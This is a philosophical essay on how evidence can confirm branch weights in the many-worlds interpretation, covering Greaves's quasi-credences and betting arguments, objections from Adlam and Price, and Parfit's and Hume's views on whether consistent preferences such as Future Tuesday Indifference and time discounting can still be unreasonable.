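On the standard account, named after Thomas Bayes, someone who observes E should change her credence in a theory T to

P(T given E) = P(E given T) × P(T) / P(E)

For example, suppose she has credence 1/2 that a coin is fair and 1/2 that it lands heads 90% of the time. Her credence that the next toss will be heads is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7. If she sees heads, her credence that the coin is biased rises to 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64. If she sees tails, it falls to 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17.

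Suppose Alice is about to measure an electron's spin and has credence 1/2 in each of two theories, High and Low. High assigns "up" a weight of 0.8, and Low assigns it 0.2. If only one result occurs and the weights are chances, seeing "up" should raise her credence in High to 0.8, and seeing "down" should lower it to 0.2.

If both theories say that the world branches, each implies that "up" is certain to occur in some branch. P(E given T) is then 1 for both, and the formula leaves her credence at 1/2. Measuring more electrons would not teach her anything about their weights.

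### Bets that lose in every branch

Greaves proposes that the caring measure can take the place of chance in the formula. She adapts a betting argument on which, in a world with one outcome, someone who plans to update differently from Bayes's rule can accept a series of bets that is sure to lose her money. Greaves argues that an agent's caring measure fixes her odds on the results of a measurement, just as credences do in a world with one outcome, so a bookmaker can exploit her in the same way if she plans to depart from the rule.

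Suppose Alice is fond of High. She plans to raise her credence in it to 0.8 if she sees "up", but to dismiss "down" as a fluke and stay at 0.5. Before the measurement, she sells the bookmaker a ticket that pays $1 if High is true, for 50 cents. She also buys a ticket that pays 30 cents in the up branch. She thinks 15 cents is a fair price for it, because the up branch's weight, averaged over the two theories, is 0.5. After the measurement, each successor buys back the first ticket at the price that now seems fair to her.

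| | Up successor | Down successor |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the ticket on High | +50 cents | +50 cents |
| Buying it back | −80 cents | −50 cents |
| Ticket on "up" | 30 − 15 = +15 cents | −15 cents |
| Total | −15 cents | −15 cents |

Neither successor needs to find out which theory is true. Greaves says a loss in every branch is as bad as a guaranteed loss, because what happens to Alice's successors is her future. If Alice had planned to lower her credence to 0.2 on seeing "down", the successor who saw it would have bought the ticket back cheaply, and the bookmaker would not have made that profit.

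Greaves calls her proposal a conjecture and admits that the argument for it does not work against someone who insists that the result is irrelevant and keeps her old credences. In the example, if Alice did this, she would sell the ticket for 50 cents and buy it back at the same price in both branches.

She would lose money in both branches on a different ticket if she valued it by multiplying her credence in High by the weight High gives the up branch. This ticket pays $1 only in the up branch, and only if High is true, so she values it at 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 cents and buys it for that price. She also sells, for 25 cents, a promise to pay 50 cents in the up branch. Her up successor still has credence 1/2 in High, so she sells the ticket for 50 cents and uses the money to keep the promise. In the down branch, the ticket and the promise are both void, so each successor is 15 cents poorer.

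### One measure for theories and branches

Whether this closes the gap depends on whether Alice should multiply a credence by a caring weight. In *On the Everettian epistemic problem* (2007), Greaves argues that she should. No rational person is certain of a physical theory, so Alice needs a way to make decisions while considering both theories in which the world branches and theories in which it doesn't. Greaves multiplies Alice's credence in each branching theory by her caring measure under that theory, and calls the result a quasi-credence. Bayes's rule then applies to quasi-credences.

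Greaves acknowledges that she has no conclusive argument for treating branches this way, though she thinks the many-worlds interpretation would be "sunk" without it. Suppose we accept ordinary decision theory for an uncertain agent in one world, and caring weights for an agent who is sure that the world branches. Greaves then finds it implausible that someone unsure whether the world branches should use neither method.

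Greaves and Myrvold, in *Everett and evidence* (2008, published in a book in 2010), gave the proposal a more general basis. They wanted an account of evidence that didn't assume any branching theory was true, since the evidence for quantum mechanics was itself in question. They start from conditions on an agent's preferences among bets. *Chance in the Everett interpretation* (2016) stresses that these conditions are entirely independent of quantum mechanics. An agent who meets them acts as though a single measure covered both the theories and the results.

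In *Solution(?) to the Everettian Evidential Problem*, a talk on the joint work, Greaves credits the underlying mathematics to Savage and Bruno de Finetti, among others. De Finetti showed how someone could learn from frequencies without first believing in chances. If she thinks only the number of heads in a series of tosses matters, not their order, she bets as though the coin had a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads. Unless she was already certain of that chance, a long run of tosses brings her odds close to the frequency she observes. The same mathematics applies to an agent in a branching world who bets on a series of measurements.

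The Alice who ignores results can therefore do so consistently only if she never gave "up" different weights under High and Low when betting. If she would pay more for a ticket on "up" when she was sure of High than when she was sure of Low, she has already treated the result as relevant. But the conditions don't require her to make that distinction. *Everett's Missing Postulate and the Born Rule* (2019), which defends the account, notes that Greaves and Myrvold were clear that the values of the weights must come from some additional argument.

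Greaves and Myrvold's approach allows experience to count against the Born rule. Dawid and Thebault (2014) argue that the Deutsch–Wallace proof gives a believer in branching no reason to abandon the theory if observed frequencies contradict the rule, because the proof requires her to care about branches in proportion to their weight, whatever she has seen. They think Greaves and Myrvold avoid this problem, but they doubt the scientific value of the result.

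### Whether every result confirms branching

A believer in branching might instead keep the ordinary formula and accept that P(E given T) is 1. Greaves calls this Naive Conditionalization and shows that it makes branching far too easy to confirm. Suppose someone divides her credence equally between a one-world theory, in which each of ten electrons has an independent chance of 1/2 of being up, and a branching theory with equal weights. Any particular sequence of ten results has a chance of 1/1,024 under the first theory but is certain to occur under the second. Whatever she sees, her credence in branching rises to 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%.

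Greaves takes this to refute the rule. With quasi-credences, both theories give the sequence 1/1,024, so her credence stays at 1/2.

Price thinks the rule may be right and the problem may be with the theory. In his example, a coin toss assigns a woman to one of two groups, and she is then put to sleep. The first group will be woken once, on a day chosen at random from five. The second will be woken on all five days, with a drug to make them forget the earlier wakings. She wakes and learns that it is Thursday. Everyone in the second group is awake on Thursday, but only a fifth of the first group is, so it seems that her credence that she is in the second group should be 5/6.

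In the quantum version, people in the second group are woken only once, on a day determined by a measurement with five equally weighted results. Each therefore has five successors, one for each day. Price sees no clear reason why someone who wakes on Thursday should now reason differently. If he is right, every observation supports a theory on which everything happens, and he does not regard this as a point in the theory's favour.

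Even if Price is right about the rule, the rule can't test a caring measure, because it raises the credence of every branching theory by the same factor, whatever weights the theory assigns. Alice would still be unable to choose between High and Low. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) accepts that an observation should not count as strong support for branching just because some branch of tiny weight contains it.

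### Caring about someone is not evidence

In *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation*, Adlam (2014) objects to quasi-credences themselves. She says that letting concern for particular people affect a credence is a paradigm of irrational belief. She therefore sees no justification for multiplying a credence by a caring weight and updating the product as if it were an ordinary credence.

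Multiplying credence by concern is harmless when the cook chooses a soup. If she has credence 1/2 that the tenth guest will come, and would give him a tenth of her concern if he did, she can reasonably give his taste a weight of 0.05. But suppose that guest is at the table and does not know which of two cooks is in the kitchen. One gives the tenth guest a tenth of her concern, the other gives him half, and he starts with credence 1/2 in each. If he multiplies in the same way when he learns that he is the tenth guest, he gets 0.05 for the first cook and 0.25 for the second, and so updates to credence 5/6 that the more attentive cook is there. This is absurd, because there would be a tenth guest whichever cook it was.

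Greaves could answer that Alice's caring weights don't affect her beliefs in this way. She describes updating as a choice Alice makes in advance for all her successors. Alice has to choose the same credence for the up successor whether High or Low is true, because that successor will not know which is true.

In 2006 Greaves and Wallace had proposed judging such choices by the accuracy of the resulting beliefs. Suppose Alice measures inaccuracy by the square of the distance from the truth, and chooses a credence q in High for her up successor. Weighting the error by her credence in each theory and by how much she would care about that successor if the theory were true gives

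0.5 × 0.8 × (1 − q)² + 0.5 × 0.2 × q²

This is smallest when q is 0.8, the value Bayes's rule gives when the weights are chances. Alice accepts that the same credence will be accurate under one theory and inaccurate under the other, and she cares more about accuracy where the successor matters more to her, so she hasn't mistaken concern for evidence.

The calculation also shows why Adlam's objection is hard to dismiss. If Alice cared equally about both successors under either theory, both multipliers would be 0.25 and the best q would be 0.5, so her up successor would learn nothing from the result. The successor's beliefs about physics therefore depend on how Alice divided her concern. Adlam adds that people also have practical reasons to want certain beliefs, and she doubts that there is a uniquely rational way to balance those reasons against accuracy.

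Adlam has another argument that does not depend on caring. Someone who knows he will be copied into two rooms learns which copy he is when he looks around, but learns nothing about what the world contains. Adlam thinks that if both results occur, Alice likewise learns only which copy she is when she sees "up", and that such information should never change her credence in a theory. She also argues that if a rule allowed this, an agent would become more and more certain of branching just because the number of branches grew. That is a problem for rules that give each new copy the full credence of its world. Greaves's rule seems to avoid it, because it divides a branch's weight when the branch splits, so the total stays the same.

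Some defenders replace caring weights with Alice's credences about which branch she is in after the measurement but before she looks. Tappenden (2009), in *Evidence and Uncertainty in Everett's Multiverse*, holds that the theory cannot be tested without this uncertainty. For two branches of equal weight, *Decoherence, Branching, and the Born Rule in a Mixed-State Everettian Multiverse* derives her credences by adding a second display, which shows a diamond in the down branch in one arrangement and in the up branch in another. Alice's credence that she will see the diamond should not depend on how the display is linked to the first device. If so, "up" and "down" must both have the same credence as the diamond, so each gets 1/2.

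This avoids multiplying a credence by a degree of concern, since both numbers now express uncertainty. But when Alice looks, she still learns only which branch she is in, so she also has to reject Adlam's claim that this can't bear on a theory. Wallace argues that in a branching world almost all our beliefs, apart from those about fundamental physics, concern our own location. If evidence about location never bore on theories, hardly any experiment could give us evidence about that physics. This is a serious drawback of Adlam's principle, although she would reply that the many-worlds interpretation is what makes it so serious.

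### What would make a caring measure correct

Price asks what it would mean for one caring measure to be right. He imagines a heretic who knows that an electron's two results have equal weight but cares twice as much about her successor who sees "down". She applies the Born rule to a quantum state other than the actual one. Her bets are consistent, so no bookmaker can make her lose in every branch.

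In a single world, someone who expected "down" two thirds of the time could measure 300 electrons and find that only 150 were down. But the heretic already knew that some of her successors would count 150 and others 200, so a count of 150 need not make her think that she cared about the wrong people.

Greaves hopes to use evidence to identify the actual quantum state, after which the heretic's rule would at least look needlessly complicated. Price objects that this is circular, because her account of evidence relies on an agent's betting odds. Those odds depend on the caring measure, and he had asked what made that measure correct.

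The same difficulty affects people who happen to be in an unusual branch. Adlam describes observers who reason as carefully as we do, but whose results lead them to a theory just like quantum mechanics except with the wrong weights. Greaves can only give the same answer as for the agents who break the Born rule and prosper, which is that such branches have little weight.

*Chance in the Everett interpretation* replies that the problem arises for every theory of chance. A fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row, and anyone who saw this would reasonably reach the wrong conclusion. Adlam thinks the cases differ because guiding credence is part of what it means to be a chance, whereas a branch weight is a physical quantity whose definition doesn't include how anyone should use it. Wallace suggests that branching may make it possible to derive the link between chance and credence from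 weaker assumptions than a single world requires. Blackshaw and Franklin (2026), in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, describe probability in these theories as still strongly contested.

### Basic and derived weights

Garrabrant wanted to leave room for error in his weights on universes, so he distinguished two kinds of belief. A terminal belief is a basic weight, such as caring more about simple universes. An instrumental belief is one a person holds because she thinks it follows from her basic weights.

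Garrabrant gives the example of someone who thinks a coin is fair when it lands heads 90% of the time. She cares more about universes in which coins behave as they have in the past, and most coins she has seen were fair. But she has overlooked that he chose this coin for a thought experiment. Her belief is instrumental, and it is wrong because it does not follow from her basic weights once she takes everything she knows into account. Garrabrant says her preference for simple universes cannot be wrong if it is terminal.

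Evidence can therefore correct a great deal. Suppose a man sees a coin land heads in ninety of a hundred tosses and bets heavily on tails. If he has miscounted, or misjudged what his own weights imply, someone can show him his mistake. But if he simply cares more about universes in which coins reverse their past behaviour, more tosses will not help. He learns more from each head about which universes he is in, but he can still care most about those in which the next toss is tails.

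Ordinary Bayesians make a similar concession, since they let a man start with any consistent credences, including a high credence that coins reverse themselves. But that man is predicting how this coin will behave, and if it lands heads another thousand times, he was badly wrong. The man with the unusual basic weights made no prediction about the coin. He knew that it would keep landing heads in some universes, and he cared less about those.

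## Whether consistent indifference can still be unreasonable

The man who cares most about universes in which coins reverse themselves has not miscounted anything or made a false prediction, so if something is wrong with him, it must be what he cares about. On one influential view, there can't be anything wrong with what he cares about.

In *Of the influencing motives of the will* (1739), the philosopher David Hume allowed only two ways for a desire or feeling to be unreasonable. It may depend on believing in something that doesn't exist, or it may lead someone to choose a means that won't achieve his end. In both cases the real fault is in a belief. A man who wants a piece of fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop wanting it when he learns that it isn't. But if he already knows how it tastes and still wants it, he is not making a mistake.

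Hume argued that beliefs can be false because they represent the world, but that feelings don't represent anything. He thought being angry could no more contradict the truth than being thirsty or more than five feet tall. He concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, or to prefer what one admits is a lesser good to a greater one.

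The cook knows that the tenth guest is coming and what he likes, but she ignores him because his surname begins with R. If Hume is right, the guest can call her unkind but not unreasonable.

### A man who does not mind about Tuesdays

In 1984 Derek Parfit described a man whose indifference seems consistent but unreasonable. The man cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. Given a choice between agony next Tuesday and mild pain next Wednesday, he chooses the agony. Parfit called this Future Tuesday Indifference.

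The man has no false beliefs that would explain his choice. He knows that the pain will be just as bad on a Tuesday, that he is the one who will feel it, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. Parfit accepted that people can have good reasons for choosing the worse of two pains, such as penance or a wish to toughen themselves, but this man has no such reason.

His preferences at any one time don't conflict either. Suppose the agony is worth −100 and the mild pain −5, and he gives future Tuesdays a weight of 0 and other days a weight of 1. The Tuesday operation is then worth 0 × (−100) = 0 and the Wednesday operation 1 × (−5) = −5, so he prefers the Tuesday operation. He can rank any number of operations this way without his preferences forming a cycle. He can be certain of the agony and still have preferences, because he gives weight to other days.

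Parfit nonetheless called him irrational, by which he meant open to rational criticism. His objection concerns how someone chooses between pains when he knows how bad each will be. The fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it, and Parfit thought it irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason. He didn't consider people irrational for their tastes, however unusual, such as loving or hating cold showers or being unable to bear the sound of squeaking chalk.

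Parfit made a similar criticism of a man who cares greatly about everyone within a mile of his home and very little about anyone further away. This man gives generously after a nearby flood, but would give nothing if the victims lived a mile and a quarter away. Parfit objected to drawing an arbitrary line between people whose suffering is the same. He did not think it irrational to care more about one's own community, or even to care about nobody else. The cook's rule about surnames also draws an arbitrary line, so on Parfit's view her guest can call her unreasonable. Ruth cares only about universes with a god, so she at least chooses them for something they contain.

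Parfit (2001) later distinguished what people have reason to want from what it is rational for them to want. If someone falsely believes that his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to. When people know the relevant facts, what they have reason to want is also what it is rational for them to want. The man who ignores Tuesdays knows the facts, so he can't be excused by a false belief, as the hotel guest can.

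A follower of Hume can reply that Parfit is assuming what Hume denied. Parfit thinks the painfulness of an experience gives anyone a reason to avoid it, while on Hume's view it gives a reason only to someone who minds the pain. Most people find the man's choice absurd, which supports Parfit, but Hume's follower can say they are only reacting to how strange he is.

### What such a man would be like

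Sharon Street defended this man in 2009. She holds that what people have reason to do depends on their own attitudes, so she cannot call him mistaken if his attitudes are fully consistent. She argued that he seems less irrational once we imagine his life in detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses two ways she imagined his life.

He might care about Tuesday's pain as soon as Tuesday begins, as Parfit's original man does. His preferences on Monday would then conflict with his preferences on Tuesday. Suppose he is due to have a mildly painful operation on Wednesday. On Monday he would pay a dollar to have an agonising one on Tuesday instead. Just after midnight he would pay a hundred dollars to change it back, leaving him with the original operation and $101 less. If he foresaw this, he would either keep the Wednesday appointment or find a way to stop himself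 from changing it back.

Street's critic says it is almost as if a new agent took over the man's body every Tuesday. We may therefore object because he imposes pain on someone who doesn't consent to it, or because he keeps undoing his own plans. Neither objection shows that the indifference itself is irrational.

Street's other character, Indy, remains indifferent to pain on Tuesdays themselves. Because of some strange evolutionary history, he becomes detached from pain once a week, as a Buddhist monk might from the pain of hot coals. He still feels the pain, but he is calm about it before, during and after. It no longer seems odd that he schedules operations for Tuesdays, just as it wouldn't be odd for anyone to book an operation for a day when the hospital has an anaesthetist.

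The critic objects that Indy doesn't have the attitude Parfit described, which is to disregard pain because of the day it falls on. If Indy suffers less on Tuesdays, he may just prefer to have pain when it will make him suffer less. He could even be locked in a dungeon without a calendar, notice one day that he no longer minded pain, and conclude that it was Tuesday.

To separate the two motives, the critic offers Indy a choice. He can fully experience intense suffering on Tuesday, after a machine convinces him that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself, or he can have moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays and had just been able to avoid it. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

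This is a good objection to using Indy to defend Parfit's man, but it doesn't show that someone who would choose the machine on Tuesday is making a mistake. The critic relies on the intuition that such a person is irrational. A defender of Street's position could accept that the person will suffer terribly, and that we would never choose as he does, but still deny that he has a reason to choose differently.

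### Caring less about what is later

Nobody is known to ignore future Tuesdays, but many people care less about pleasures and pains that are further in the future. Parfit calls this the bias towards the near. Economists call it pure time preference, and often represent it by a constant yearly discount. At a rate of 3%, an outcome n years away has 1/1.03ⁿ of the weight it would have now.

| Years away | Weight | Number of harms at that time that count as much as one today |
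|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 500 | 0.0000004 | 2.6 million |

Suppose a tank of chemicals is certain to leak in 50 years and make 100 people ill. At an annual discount rate of 3%, those illnesses count as much as about 23 today. An official who used this rate would rather prevent 25 illnesses now than all 100 later, even though she is certain the tank will leak and knows the later victims will be just as ill.

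Another official might give the leak the same weight because she is not sure it will happen. If there is a 2.9% chance each year that someone will make the tank safe, the chance that it will still be dangerous in 50 years is about 23%. The two officials would spend the same amount on preventing the leak. But if they learned that nobody would make the tank safe unless they acted now, the second official would raise the leak's weight from 0.23 to 1. The first would not change hers, because she was already certain the tank would leak.

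Few people object to the second official's discount. Parfit (1984) says in *Rationality and Time* that on every plausible theory of self-interest, people should discount for uncertainty but not for mere remoteness. Jeremy Bentham had advised people to consider how soon a pleasure would come. C. I. Lewis suggested that Bentham may only have meant that nearer pleasures are usually more certain. Parfit points out that the advice would then have been redundant, because Bentham had already told people to consider how likely a pleasure was.

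People's choices don't always show whether they discount later pain. Parfit describes a patient who can have a painful treatment now, or wait a year for equipment that will halve the pain. Suppose the treatment would be worth −100 now and −50 in a year. If he cares half as much about pain a year away, he counts the later treatment as only −25. But waiting would also give him a year to dread it. If the dread is worse than −75, he has the treatment now, and someone watching might wrongly conclude that he doesn't discount later pain.

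### Discounting without changing one's mind

Some discounting makes a person's preferences conflict over time. Parfit decides that in five minutes he will rip a plaster off his leg rather than ease it off slowly. When the moment comes, he eases it off. He says this happens because the same delay makes more difference to us when it is close.

Suppose someone can have a reward worth 10 in May or one worth 15 in June, and she multiplies the value of a reward n months away by 1/(1 + n). In March, the May reward is worth 10/3 ≈ 3.3 to her and the June reward 15/4 = 3.75, so she plans to wait for June. In May, the May reward is worth 10 and the June reward 15/2 = 7.5, so she takes the May reward.

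A constant discount rate avoids this. If each month's delay reduces a reward's weight by a fifth, the June reward is worth 0.8 × 15 = 12 for every 10 that the May reward is worth, whenever she compares them, so she waits as she planned.

Hume admitted that he might regret the weakness that made him abandon his plans. Parfit asks whether anything else is wrong with a bias towards the near future by imagining a man called Proximus, who has this bias, knows the facts, thinks clearly and doesn't regret it. If Proximus also discounts at a constant rate, we can't criticise him for inconsistency.

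Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, would have called even consistent indifference to one's future unreasonable, because he thought a reasonable person should care equally about every part of his life. In 1928 Frank Ramsey wrote that discounting later enjoyments was ethically indefensible and came from a weak imagination. He had been more relaxed three years earlier, when he told a Cambridge discussion society that the world would eventually cool and everything would die, but that this mattered almost nothing now once discounted at a compound rate.

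Parfit thinks the best argument against the bias toward the near is that a pain will not hurt any less because it comes later. Parfit (1995) adds that the later pain will be just as much ours, and compares the bias to Future Tuesday Indifference.

The comparison is inexact because a smooth discount has no arbitrary cutoff. Parfit also imagined a man who cares equally about everything in the next 12 months and half as much about anything later. This man would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks in 11 months, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. Parfit found this harder to defend than caring gradually less about more distant pain.

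### Proximus's defence

Proximus can reply that people already consider more than how much a pain hurts. A self-interested man cares more about his own toothache than a stranger's, though the stranger's hurts just as much. Proximus asks why, if it is reasonable to consider who will feel a pain, he can't also consider when they will feel it.

The self-interested man might answer that a stranger's toothache doesn't hurt him, while his own will hurt him whenever it comes. Parfit replies that this shows only that differences between people are not the same as differences in time, not why only the first should matter. Someone who thinks everybody's pain matters equally can reject both biases, but someone who defends self-interest needs another argument.

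Proximus can also point out that most people care about timing in another way. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, unable to remember whether he has had an operation. The nurse knows he is one of two patients. One had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday, and a drug then erased his memory of it. The other will have one hour of equally painful surgery later today.

Parfit would prefer to be the first patient, although that would mean ten hours of agony in the past instead of one in the future. If the nurse told him that he was, he would be certain that he had suffered terribly, and he would be relieved. The example does not depend on the missing memories, since he would also rather remember five hours of pain than remember two and have one more to come.

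Most people would share these preferences and would not call them irrational. Parfit objects to explaining them by the fact that we can affect the future but not the past, because people also dread a future they can't affect. A prisoner who knows that nothing he does will prevent his torture this afternoon doesn't feel about it as he would if it had happened yesterday. If it can be reasonable to care less about a pain because it is over, it is harder to say that the timing of a pain can never matter.

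This defence is less useful to the official with the tank. The people she could help now and the people she could help in 50 years are all strangers to her, so she is not putting her own interests before other people's. Nobody's illness is in the past, either. If she gives the later victims less weight, she has to explain why the timing of their illness matters.

Someone who discounts her own future might justify this by how much she will change. David Lewis proposed that the mental connections that matter in survival come in degrees and can weaken as memories fade. A woman of 30 may have so little in common with herself at 80 that she cares less about her old age. But her reason is then the weaker connection, not the delay. If she expected to keep her memories and character for 50 years, she would have no reason of this kind to discount.

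### Refusing to care about branch weight

Greaves defends caring about branch weights by comparing it to self-interest, and concedes that it would be "perfectly consistent" to refuse to care about either branch weights or one's own future. A man who did not care about his future at all would smoke, refuse to see a dentist and probably die young, but none of this would trouble him now. Greaves thinks the norm of caring by branch weight, like the norm of self-interest, still applies to someone who consistently rejects it.

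She is right that a norm does not fail just because someone can consistently reject it. Only a follower of Hume would infer that there is nothing wrong with rejecting it. Greaves adds that we already expect more than consistency from people making ordinary gambles. Suppose someone prefers a 30% chance of a prize to a 10% chance, and the 10% chance to a 20% chance. These preferences aren't circular, but most of us would call them unreasonable, and some axioms of decision theory forbid them.

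This answers an objection to the norm, but it doesn't show that the norm exists. If a man asks why he should care about the person who will wake up in his bed tomorrow, we can say that this person will remember today, share his character and try to carry out his plans. Most people think these things matter. But both of Alice's successors are connected to her in these ways, so these connections can't explain why she should care four times as much about the one in the down branch.

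Greaves recognises that these connections can't be all that matters. She proposes a broader relation that includes whatever else matters, and says that Alice's successors bear it to her in proportion to their branch weights. But this only restates the norm, because someone who asked why branch weight should matter will also ask why the relation should depend on it.

The man who neglects his future also differs from many people who would reject branch weights. Price's agent, for example, neglects no one, because she won't let any successor fall below a minimum. She gives a successor in a low-weight branch more protection than Greaves would.

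Parfit's best argument against Proximus may favour Price's agent. A pain hurts just as much if it comes later, and the olives taste just as bad in a low-weight branch. Greaves could answer as Proximus did, by saying that she considers both how bad things are in a branch and how much of her future lies there. But if that answer works for branch weights, she needs another reason to reject it when Proximus applies it to time. An evolutionary explanation won't provide one, since natural selection may have made people impatient too.

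Greaves's better argument is that the alternatives are unworkable. The man who ignores Tuesdays could easily treat them like other days, because a week has a definite number of days, but an agent who wanted to treat all branches equally would have no definite number of branches to divide her concern among. This is a good reason not to count branches, but Price's agent only needs to know whether any successor will fall below the minimum, which doesn't require a count.
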